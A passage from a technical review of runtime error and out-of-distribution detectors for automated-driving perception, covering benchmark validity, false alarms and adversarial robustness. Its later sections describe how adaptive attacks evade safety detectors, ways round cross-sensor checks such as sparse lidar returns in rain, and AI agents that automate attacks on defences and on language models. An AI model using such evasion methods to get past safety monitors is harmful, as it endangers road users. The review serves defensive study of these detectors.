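| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise but does not show how the detector performs in fog. When CUBICS combines the situations, weighted by how often each occurs, it gives the same 65 per cent but with 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for how little is known about rare situations and about how rare they are.

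These measurements are of a perception model, but a developer could count a detector's alarms on the model's errors in the same way. This would give little evidence. The fog row, for example, contains only 17 misses. Even if the detector caught all of them and the misses were independent, the developer could claim only that its coverage in fog was above 84 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

CUBICS assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation and that the outcomes are interchangeable. It gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so its estimates can be slow to change when a model gets worse. It also needs correct labels for the weather and light. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, even a small share noticeably raised the figure for fog. Defining situations more finely would make a constant failure rate more plausible,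 but ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most with almost no observations. The combined figure covers only situations that somebody has defined, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for novel or adversarial conditions.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) updates confidence in a safety-case claim during operation. Its example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives the claim a high initial belief. In operation, an indicator checks windows of ten frames and records a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half of the cones. A window without violations raises confidence in the claim slightly. If a window contains violations, the method adds them to the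 evidence and then moves some belief directly to disbelief.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately count violations twice because they want a prompt warning more than an exact Bayesian calculation. The result is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate. It suits a fleet operator who has to decide when to step in, but an engineer could not use it in a coverage formula.

The indicator counts a frame with no cones as a success, so an hour on an empty road would wrongly raise confidence in the claim that the network detects cones. The method assumes that successive windows are independent, although they will often show the same cones. It also requires a count of the cones the network missed. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested it in a simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone. A car on the road would need another source for those positions, such as a second sensor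 or people who label the recordings afterwards.

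## Do benchmark scores predict what a detector catches in operation?

Labelled failures from real driving are scarce, so researchers mostly compare detectors on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with known answers. Some detectors now get nearly everything right on them. But most benchmarks measure how well a detector tells unusual images from ordinary ones, and this can differ widely from the share of the model's errors it catches, which a developer needs to know before counting the detector as a safety mechanism.

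### How a benchmark produces a score

A simple OOD benchmark uses two image collections with no classes in common. Researchers train the model on one, such as CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. Test images from that collection count as normal, and images from the other, such as photographs of house numbers, count as abnormal. The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes other ways to obtain abnormal images: holding back some classes during training, adding blur or noise to ordinary images, or applying an adversarial attack.

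The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarises how well the detector's scores separate abnormal images from normal ones. The curve plots the share of abnormal images caught against the share of normal images flagged as the threshold moves. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the ten frames used earlier to explain thresholds, the model's four misses can stand in for the abnormal images and the six correct frames for the normal ones. The missed frame has the higher score in 21 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

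The false positive rate at 95 per cent detection (FPR95) is measured at a single threshold. Researchers lower the threshold until the detector catches at least 95 per cent of the abnormal images, then report the share of normal images that it flags. In the ten frames, the detector would have to catch all four misses and would then also flag two of the six other frames, so its FPR95 is 33 per cent. On an OOD benchmark, a false positive is an alarm on any normal image, even one that the model got wrong, so it is not always a false alarm in the safety engineer's sense.

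Neither score measures what share of alarms are correct when anomalies are rare. Suppose an image has a million pixels, of which 1,000 belong to an anomalous object. A detector that catches 95 per cent of those and flags 1 per cent of the rest flags 950 pixels correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Average precision reveals this problem because it is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all detection levels. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on simulated road scenes. One version of a Mahalanobis method reached a pixel-level AUROC of 0.99 but an average precision of only 0.28.

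### Strange inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that good OOD scores can give a false impression of safety. For example, suppose a model processes ten frames, each with one pedestrian, six ordinary and four in carnival costume, and misses two pedestrians from each group. Detector A flags all four costumed pedestrians and nothing else, so it catches two of the four misses. Detector B flags both ordinary misses and one of the costumed misses, so it catches three.

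| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Strange frames flagged | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Ordinary frames flagged | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Model's misses caught | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| False alarms | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Detector A gets a perfect score on an OOD benchmark, while detector B scores worse than chance because it flags ordinary frames more often than strange ones. However, B is better for the emergency brake on both measures that matter.

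Guérin and colleagues looked for this effect in real data. They paired each of three ordinary image collections with nine abnormal sets: three collections with new classes, three kinds of image degradation and three adversarial attacks. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which set each image came from. In the scenarios with new classes, the network is wrong on every abnormal image by definition, but it also made errors on ordinary images, so the perfect detector caught less than 93 per cent of the network's errors in the median scenario. The share was lower for degraded and attacked images, and there the perfect detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

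The result would be worse with a realistic mix of images. Suppose a model gets every strange image wrong and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If half of the images are strange, a perfect OOD detector catches 95 per cent of the errors. If one image in a hundred is strange, the same detector catches only 17 per cent, because most of the errors occur on ordinary images.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, box abstraction and the energy score. Box abstraction clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it was not notably better than the others at recognising abnormal images. A developer who chose a detector by its OOD results could therefore have passed over the one that caught the most errors. The aim of catching errors also affects how a detector should be built. When the researchers fitted a simple box monitor only to training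 images that the network had classified correctly, the share of errors it caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent on average, with no visible loss of precision.

These experiments used small images and networks that are now old, so the percentages are outdated, but the argument behind them still applies.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the same methods for a different reason. They accept the goal of recognising unfamiliar inputs but argue that a classifier's uncertainty and features are the wrong things to measure. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous image. They report that larger models, more data and training on outliers do not remove the problem. For the emergency brake, though, an alarm on an ordinary but ambiguous frame may be needed if the model has missed a person in it.

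A detector can recognize unfamiliar conditions without predicting how accurate the network will be on a given image. In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) trained a network on simulated street scenes at dawn and added a branch that reconstructs the input image. They tested it on 1,775 further dawn images and 13,921 images from other conditions, such as night, fog and winter. Reconstruction quality averaged over 50 images separated dawn from the other conditions without error. The network's pixel labels were much less accurate outside the dawn scenes, so the alarm would be a useful warning about conditions in general. But reconstruction quality alone did not indicate the network's accuracy on individual images. Among the unfamiliar images, accuracy fell slightly as reconstruction improved.

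### Three monitors on 79 datasets

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) reported a less favorable result in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They tested a monitor that tries to reconstruct the image, a box abstraction monitor and one that uses the network's output confidence. They made 79 datasets from traffic signs and everyday photographs, with new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts such as snow and fog, or adversarial changes. Their main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong.

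They concluded that the three monitors were no more accurate than a random monitor, and found no statistically significant difference between them. When they mixed Belgian signs into the input of a classifier for German signs, the monitors scored 0.01, 0.23 and 0.03. The confidence monitor flagged 99 per cent of the ordinary German signs.

Individual results varied much more than this conclusion suggests. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on German signs in heavy snow but −0.28 in heavy fog. On the everyday photographs, it scored higher in fog (0.47) than in snow (−0.01). A developer who tested only one of these combinations could have judged the monitor effective or useless, depending on which one they chose.

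The monitors also lowered scores on ordinary images by cancelling correct answers. On ordinary German signs, the sign classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor.

This study is also dated. Its classifier had about 100,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and better monitors have appeared since. But its tuning method is still instructive, because Ferreira and colleagues used only ordinary data, as a developer without examples of failure would have to. Many studies with better results instead pick the threshold that works best on the test set. Guérin and colleagues did this for five of their six detectors, and Genilotti and colleagues did it for one of their main scores.

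### The same detector in another place

The 2024 study by Henriksson and colleagues, in which the detector rejects doubtful pixels, also measured what happens when the test images come from a different place and camera. The three networks had learned from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities. The table gives the share of pixels that still had a label once the error was down to the 15 per cent limit:

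| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, small | DeepLab, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, cities not used in training | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| KITTI-360 validation set, Karlsruhe | 86% | 46% | 93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

To reach the required error, the detector had to reject less than 2 per cent of the pixels on Cityscapes but more than 99 per cent on the American images, which would leave the car practically blind. Even with the best network, a developer would have had to accept an error of about 29 per cent to keep half of the pixels in BDD100K. On several test sets, a stricter threshold raised PSPNet's error because the detector was removing correct pixels. PSPNet was the most accurate network on Cityscapes, but the large DeepLab network was more accurate on every other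 set.

Part of the drop may have little to do with safety. The datasets differ in camera position and labelling rules, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so a network can lose points for following a different labelling convention. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Their results are also too favourable in one respect, because they chose the range of thresholds separately for each image, which a car could not do while driving. The study still shows that the Cityscapes figure cannot be used to estimate how a detector would perform in America, but these flaws mean that its own results cannot be used for that either.

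### Sofas on the road

Several benchmarks test detectors on driving scenes. In most of them, the detector must mark every pixel of any object outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. Fishyscapes, first published in 2019, has one part with foreign objects pasted into Cityscapes images and another with photographs of real hazards on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, has an anomaly track and an obstacle track. The anomaly track uses pictures from the internet, and the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists an aircraft, a cat and a sofa among the objects in them. The obstacle track has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 different obstacles.

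Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, collected published results on the obstacle track and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, an older set of 1,043 photographs with small obstacles. A selection shows how much the verdict depends on the benchmark and the score:

| Method | Obstacle track: average precision | FPR95 | LostAndFound: average precision | FPR95 |
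|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, trained with outliers | 95% | 0.08% | 79% | 23% |
| LR, built on a general segmentation model | 92% | 0.2% | 84% | 100% |
| Highest softmax value | 16% | 17% | 30% | 33% |

LR's false-positive rate of 100 per cent means that it could catch 95 per cent of the abnormal pixels in LostAndFound only by flagging every normal pixel too. Yet its average precision there was the second best of all the methods. This may be because LR assigns no region to some objects, so lowering the threshold cannot recover them. RbA leads the obstacle track when the benchmark counts pixels, but four other methods beat it when the benchmark counts whole objects, because a large object no longer outweighs a small one.

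The scoring rules also make the task easier than it would be in a car. According to Shoeb and colleagues, both benchmarks score only the road area and ignore predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. The obstacle track counts whole objects at a threshold chosen using the correct answers.

A benchmark score can overstate what a detector catches in operation if the detector's training resembles the test. Many of the best methods train on outliers, typically by pasting objects from another image collection into street scenes. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this and includes the pasted-object part of Fishyscapes among its five tests. Shoeb and colleagues left that part out of their comparison because a detector may learn to recognise pasted objects instead of unknown ones. In their experiments, training on outliers also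 reduced accuracy on ordinary classes by about two percentage points, a loss that an anomaly score does not measure.

### Where scores stand now

By March 2025, Shoeb and colleagues considered the available benchmarks saturated, with little room left for the best methods to improve. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (October 2025) listed a best average precision of 95 per cent and an FPR95 of 2 per cent on RoadAnomaly, which has only 60 images. Researchers still rely on these benchmarks. For example, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares methods on Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly.

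Newer tests leave more room for improvement. Genilotti and colleagues tested methods on a version of the simulated benchmark AnoVox with 1,850 frames from ten road scenes. Most of the methods were good at deciding whether a frame contained an anomaly, and the best AUROC rounded to 1.00. Locating the object was harder, and the best pixel-level average precision was 0.68. A method called PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.99 for whole frames but a pixel-level average precision as low as 0.02, so it could detect that a frame contained an anomaly but could barely locate it. Even Dinomaly, one of the best methods, tended to miss small or distant objects, which a car would still have time to brake for.

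Other datasets cover more sensors and weather conditions. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) provides driving sequences with lidar and surrounding cameras, with unknown objects labelled in 3D. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi et al., 2026) provides 52 real driving scenes recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night-time conditions. The training scenes contain only known classes, and unknown objects appear in the validation and test scenes. *ClimaOoD* (2025) proposes realistic synthetic images instead, on the grounds that real anomalies are too rare and varied to collect in large numbers.

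### What a fleet meets

The objects in these benchmarks are a small part of what can go wrong for a car in service. The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues lists failing sensors, bad weather and difficult light, and also known objects in unusual states, such as an overturned truck. Benchmarks cover such conditions unevenly:

| In operation | Nearest benchmark material | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
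| Dirt on the lens | Blur or noise over the whole image | A patch that grows for weeks and hides one part of the scene |
| Glare | A uniform change in brightness | A low sun that washes out one side of the road |
| Sensor ageing | Added noise or shifted pixels | Slow change in a particular camera |
| Odd loads | Foreign objects lying on the road | A familiar van with a ladder sticking out behind |
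| Rare behaviour | Very little | A person running along a motorway |

The last two rows are difficult for any benchmark that defines an anomaly by its class. Vans and people are known classes, so the benchmark counts the van and the runner as normal however badly the model handles them. A single image also can't show unusual movement. Shoeb and colleagues note that moving and partly hidden unknown objects are largely absent from current research, mainly because staging them on a real road would be dangerous.

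None of the experiments above used a fleet's own record of model errors and detector alarms, so how well their scores predict performance in service remains untested. The Cityscapes results give reason to expect large differences between the two.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful because, unlike private road tests, they let everyone test detectors on the same images and find weak methods quickly and cheaply. The softmax score's 16 per cent on the obstacle track is a good reason not to road-test it for a year. Hodge and colleagues add that neural networks usually lack theoretical performance guarantees, which makes common baselines more important for certification. They also warn that results depend heavily on which OOD samples the testers choose.

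A bad benchmark score is therefore stronger evidence of how a detector will perform in operation than a good one. A detector that misses a sofa in a clear photograph is unlikely to cope with a half-hidden one in the rain, but catching the sofa is little evidence of how it will handle the woman with the umbrella.

Benchmarks could also become more relevant with little extra work. Guérin and colleagues point out that researchers can run the model on the same labelled images, mark where it was wrong, and score the detector against those errors. Detectors would then no longer score higher for rejecting frames that the model handles well, though the images would be no more realistic.

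### Building an operational test set

A test set that supports a safety claim would have to start with the perception model installed in the car. The developer would record ordinary driving with the production cameras, including old and dirty ones, and have people label the pedestrians. The developer would then run the model on these recordings to find which people it missed and which misses were dangerous.

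The recordings should be sequences from all the car's sensors, as Shoeb and colleagues recommend for future datasets, so that the test includes movement and can evaluate detectors that compare sensors. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues add that the test should include every threat identified in the safety analysis. Some threats will be too rare to record by chance, so the developer can stage them but must report those results separately. The recordings should also include long stretches in which the model makes no mistakes, because false alarms show up there. The developer must fix the alarm threshold before the test begins.

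The choice of which frames to keep can bias the measured detection rate. The survey says that companies commonly store frames during operation and label them later. If the car stores only frames that triggered an alarm, the test set will exclude any model errors that the detector missed. Suppose the model misses 100 pedestrians and the detector flags 60 of those misses. A test set built from alarms would contain only the 60, so the detector would appear to catch 100 per cent. To find the other 40, the developer has to label frames chosen at random or use a separate source, such as lidar, to identify possible misses.

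## Do detectors withstand an attacker who knows about them?

Some benchmarks include adversarial images, but the attacks that produce them usually target only the perception model. A real attacker may know that the car also has a detector and look for inputs that get past both. Researchers have tested detectors this way since at least 2017, and most of the detectors failed.

### Attacking the model and the detector together

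An attack that ignores the detector only has to find an input that the model gets wrong. An adaptive attack must also keep the detector's score below the alarm threshold. The attacker treats the model and the detector as one system and searches for an input that meets both conditions.

A detector's coverage depends on whether the attacker can test inputs against it beforehand. Suppose 1,000 jacket patterns would hide the wearer from the emergency brake's perception model, and the detector raises an alarm on 990 of them. Its coverage is 99 per cent against people who pick one of these patterns at random, but zero against someone who can first try out patterns on a copy of the detector, because that person will wear one of the other ten.

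Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, consider three levels of knowledge about the detector. The attacker may be unaware of it, know it completely, or know only its type and how its developers trained it. An attacker with partial knowledge can train a similar system and develop the attack on that, because inputs that fool one network often fool another.

Keeping the detector secret is weak protection. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography. This is reasonable for a car, since anyone can buy one and examine it.

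### Ten broken detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network to separate ordinary from adversarial images, and others used statistical tests or blurred the input. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade detection. When Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

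One of the ten detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, trains the network to put adversarial images in a separate class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 per cent of attacks that were not designed to evade it. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, and on average it changed the images only 10 per cent more than an attack on the unprotected network. On small colour photographs, this type of detector performed poorly even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. To catch 70 per cent of them, it had to flag 40 per cent of ordinary images as well.

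Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these detectors tested for were side effects of particular attacks, not intrinsic to adversarial images, and that a different attack could avoid them.

### Retraining the detector

A developer might respond by training the detector on the attack that beat it. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with a statistical test by Roth and colleagues. The test is a version of the fragility check described earlier, and it alters the image by adding noise. Roth and colleagues had reported that it caught 99 per cent of adversarial images while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

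Hosseini and colleagues created adversarial images whose outputs, with and without noise, resembled those of ordinary images. The test then caught at most 2.2 per cent of them, even at a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of ordinary images. They next trained new detectors on such images and attacked those too. The results below use the same 5 per cent threshold:

| Detector | Attack | Adversarial images caught |
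|---|---|---|
| Trained on the imitation attack | The imitation attack | 62.7% |
| Trained on the imitation attack | An attack adapted to this detector | 1.7% |
| Trained over several rounds of adaptive attacks | A new adaptive attack | 2.9% |

Under adaptive attack, each detector caught fewer attacks than random alarms on 5 per cent of all images would have. Both detectors scored the attacked images as more ordinary than real ordinary images.

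Hosseini and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can classify well whether or not its outputs react to noise in a particular way. An attacker can therefore change this reaction and still get the wrong answer they want. On this view, a detector is vulnerable if it relies on a property that the model does not need for its task.

Detectors based on reconstruction error seem to have a similar weakness. Recent evidence comes from a related task, telling AI-generated images from photographs, where some detectors also measure how well a network can rebuild the image. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three such detectors on images from four generators, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero under adaptive attack. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that such attacks worked even when the attacker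 and defender used different autoencoders. SMIRK's detector also relies on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and its safety case excludes deliberate attacks. These results do not show that SMIRK's detector would fail, but they are a good reason to test it against deliberate attacks before making any claim about its resistance to them.

Detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are often not tested against attackers who know about them. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) criticises comparisons of OOD detectors for leaving out adversarial images, which are difficult for these detectors to recognise as outliers.

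### When designers test their own detectors

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences ran their own adaptive tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, some of them detectors. Almost all had passed such a test, yet the paper's attacks circumvented all thirteen and reduced their accuracy far below what the designers had claimed. Twelve of the thirteen design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

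The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and used only known techniques. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the tests had not shown that the defences worked, but not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

The test by Roth and colleagues, which was one of the thirteen, shows how misleading a weak adaptive attack can be. Its designers had suggested an attack that takes the added noise into account. Hosseini and colleagues ran that attack as well as their own. With the strongest noise, and a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of ordinary images, the test caught these shares:

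| Attack | Adversarial images caught |
|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 98.6% |
| Adaptive attack suggested by the detector's designers | 88.2% |
| Imitation of ordinary outputs | 0.0% |

Anyone who stopped after the second attack would have reported that the detector was robust. A successful attack proves that the detector can be beaten, but a failed one shows only that that attack did not work. The detector's designers also have less reason than an outsider to keep looking for a better attack.

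This matters for the best counter-example in the literature, the detector in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023). It tracks how an image's features change from one part of the network to the next, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) classifies those changes as adversarial or not.

The researchers tried two adaptive attacks on small photographs. In one, the attacker could see only whether the detector had raised an alarm. This attack started with 1,700 images that fooled the network but not the detector, and succeeded in altering 16.5 per cent of them to fool both. Against a Mahalanobis detector, it succeeded on 25.7 per cent of such images. When they trained the network with a method that makes ordinary images easier to tell from abnormal ones, the attack's success rate against their own detector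 fell to 6.8 per cent.

The other attack relied on knowing which features the detector examines, and it succeeded on 14 per cent of the images with the specially trained network. Because the detector had previously caught nearly all successful attacks, Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection on this network falls to 85 per cent at worst. On the ordinary network, the detector still caught about 83 per cent of the adversarial images it had caught before, under the only attack they report for that network.

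This is far better than 1.7 per cent, but it is not a lower limit. Most attacks make many small changes, each in the direction that improves the score. A decision tree's output jumps in steps, so these attacks have no direction to follow. Karkar and colleagues say that an attack designed for random forests could probably do better. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns more generally that a defence can appear robust merely because the attack cannot search through it effectively.

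The detector also lost accuracy on attacks it had not been trained on, even though they did not target it. Karkar and colleagues trained it on one simple attack, using a harder set of photographs with 100 classes. For four of the seven other attacks, it then caught only 73 to 75 per cent of the images that fooled the classifier.

Newer detectors come with more demanding tests. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also include attacks that take the detector into account. *Learning to Verify* recommends that researchers attack each detector directly, check that the attack makes only permitted changes, and report how often it succeeds, so that readers can judge whether a good result only reflects a weak attack. However, the newer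 detectors were tested by their own designers, and the thirteen defences had also passed their designers' tests.

### Can AI systems automate the attacks?

Independent tests are scarce partly because an expert has to study each defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences they tested. AI systems that write and run programs have since weakened this conclusion, because they can adjust the attack to each defence as an expert would.

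*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models break defences. It includes 51 working implementations of published defences, some of them detectors, and 24 simplified ones from a training course. For each defence, the language model receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a set limit. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

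In the March 2025 version, the best system broke 21 per cent of the published implementations. In the July version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a single newer model broke 30 per cent, and several systems combined broke 37 per cent. The combined systems broke 87 per cent of the simplified defences.

The systems often failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. In the March tests, they broke none of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, because they kept calling functions it did not have. An attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and the researchers had no limit on attempts. They caution that a success in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, so the models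 may have seen these in training, although giving them the relevant attack paper did not help much.

These results come from 2025 models, and more capable ones are now available. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent designed attacks on language models, mainly by recombining known ideas, and that these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Since Tramèr and colleagues also used known techniques to break the thirteen defences, the same approach could defeat many image detectors. Developers can use the same tools to test their own detectors cheaply before release, though passing would again show only that these attacks failed.

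### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier. Researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build, so there is reason to expect that robust detectors will be hard to build too. The record of failed detectors may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem, and not only that researchers have yet to find the right detector.

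The idea comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose a memory stores each binary digit three times, so a valid entry is 000 or 111. If one or two digits flip, the copies disagree and the memory can detect the error. It can correct only one flipped digit, by taking the majority. The code can therefore correct half as many errors as it can detect.

Tramèr applies this to images. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two images, such as the largest change to any pixel. A model with a detector is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly without an alarm and, for every altered image within ε, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. The classifier then works as follows on an image x̂ that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2:

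1. Run the model and the detector on x̂. If there is no alarm, return the model's label.
2. If there is an alarm, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that causes no alarm, and return the model's label for that image.

Any image x′ found in the search is close enough to the original for the detector's guarantee to apply, because

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So if x′ causes no alarm, the model's label for it is correct. The search will always find such an image, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and causes no alarm. A detector robust to changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255 therefore yields a classifier robust to changes of 4 levels. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though this detector may reject a larger number of ordinary images.

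The proof depends on three conditions. The distance must obey the triangle inequality, because the first step in the formula above relies on it. An alarm on an unaltered image must count as an error, or a detector that rejects everything would be perfectly robust. The classifier must have unlimited computing time, because it has to search all nearby images, which is impractical for a neural network.

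That last condition means the result does not rule out a practical robust detector, because a slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr thinks extra computing time is unlikely to help much, since nobody knows how to turn it into robustness and the evidence suggests that the main limit is training data. His construction needs no more data than the original detector.

He used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. If the results of one of these, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, held against every attack, it would be robust on at least 81 per cent of small photographs when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 20 levels. There should then be a classifier that is robust on 81 per cent at up to 10 levels, but the best one known reached 59 per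 cent. The detector was therefore either an unrecognised major breakthrough or less robust than it appeared.

Another of the 12, by Raghuram and colleagues, had passed its designers' adaptive test on handwritten digits. But the test allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often have replaced a 3 with a real 8, which no detector can recognise as altered. If the test's attack did not find this solution, it must have been weak.

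A detector can pass Tramèr's check and still be weak. The results Roth and colleagues reported for their detector implied a classifier that was robust on 66 per cent of images. That was below the 79 per cent already achieved, so the check gave no reason to doubt the results. Hosseini and colleagues nevertheless reduced the detector's hit rate almost to zero.

Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for adversarial patches, which change one connected part of an image as much as the attacker likes. Researchers usually measure a patch by its number of pixels, and this measure does not obey the triangle inequality. For example, a 100-pixel patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right do not combine into a single 200-pixel patch. The proof therefore does not apply directly to the patterned jacket, which resembles a patch.

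### Attacks on real sensors

Almost all of these experiments altered digital images directly. Karkar and colleagues note that attackers can also work physically, for example by making automated cars misread road signs. A physical attacker cannot set individual pixels, so the pattern on the jacket has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light.

The detector also has several chances to raise an alarm. At 50 km/h, the emergency brake needs about 14 metres to stop the car, and the camera records about 20 frames over the 28 metres before braking must begin. Suppose the jacket evades the detector in 95 per cent of frames. If the frames were independent, it would evade the detector in all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. But successive frames look alike, so a pattern that evades the detector in one frame will probably do so in the next, and the true figure would be between 36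 and 95 per cent.

In other ways, a physical attacker has more freedom. Digital tests usually limit the changes to ones a person would not notice, but a jacket can have any pattern. The attacker can also buy the same model of car and try jackets until one works. That jacket might work on every car with the same software, whereas a random hardware fault affects one car at a time.

Comparing the camera image with lidar data can expose the jacket, and Tramèr's result does not make such a check implausible. If the attacker can alter only the camera image, the proof implies that a robust classifier using both camera and lidar exists. This is easy to believe because the lidar data still show the person.

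An attacker who knows about the check would have to do more:

| Attack on one sensor | What another sensor measures | What the attacker would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A patterned jacket hides its wearer from the camera model | Lidar measures a body in the road | Interference that hides the body from the lidar as the car approaches |
| Laser pulses make an obstacle appear in the lidar data | The camera records an empty road | A convincing image of an obstacle in the same place |
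| A forged radar echo indicates an approaching object | Lidar and camera record nothing at that distance | Matching signals for both other sensors |

In the last two rows, the attacker wants the car to accept a false obstacle. An attacker who only wants to stop the car may succeed just by triggering the alarm.

The attacker may not need to forge a second signal if the check has gaps. Sensors disagree in normal driving, so developers have to allow some difference before the check raises an alarm. If the check ignores clusters of fewer than five lidar points, for instance, the attacker could wait for heavy rain, when a distant pedestrian may return only four. If a neural network interprets the lidar data, the attacker can look for inputs that fool that network too. One physical object might mislead both sensors, because the attacker can choose its shape as well as its colours.

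Cross-sensor checks are therefore likely to make attacks harder, by forcing an attacker to replace a printed jacket with equipment that has to work on a moving car. But a developer can't infer from this added difficulty what share of attacks the checks will catch. To derive a rate for a safety calculation, the developer would also have to estimate how many people are willing and able to carry out the harder attack.

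## How often do detectors raise false alarms, and what does that cost?

Attacks are rare, and so are frames on which a good perception model makes a dangerous mistake. Almost every frame that a detector checks therefore needs no alarm, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The emergency brake processes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. If the detector raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of them, it raises 360 an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. Switching the brake off for ten seconds after each alarm would keep it off all the time if the alarms were evenly spaced, and stopping the car at each alarm would make it impossible to drive.

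### From false alarms to false stops

Suppose the developer allows the car one false stop in 1,000 hours. This is not a strict limit, since a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would still make ten false stops a day. But 1,000 hours contain 36 million frames. If a single alarm stops the car, the detector may raise a false alarm on only about 3 frames in 100 million. The common practice of setting the threshold to accept 95 per cent of normal inputs gives a false alarm rate almost two million times as high.

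The developer could instead have the car stop only after five alarms in a row. If frames were independent and each caused a false alarm with probability p, five in a row would have probability p⁵. Setting p⁵ to 1 in 36 million gives p ≈ 0.031, so the detector could raise a false alarm on 3 per cent of frames and still meet the limit.

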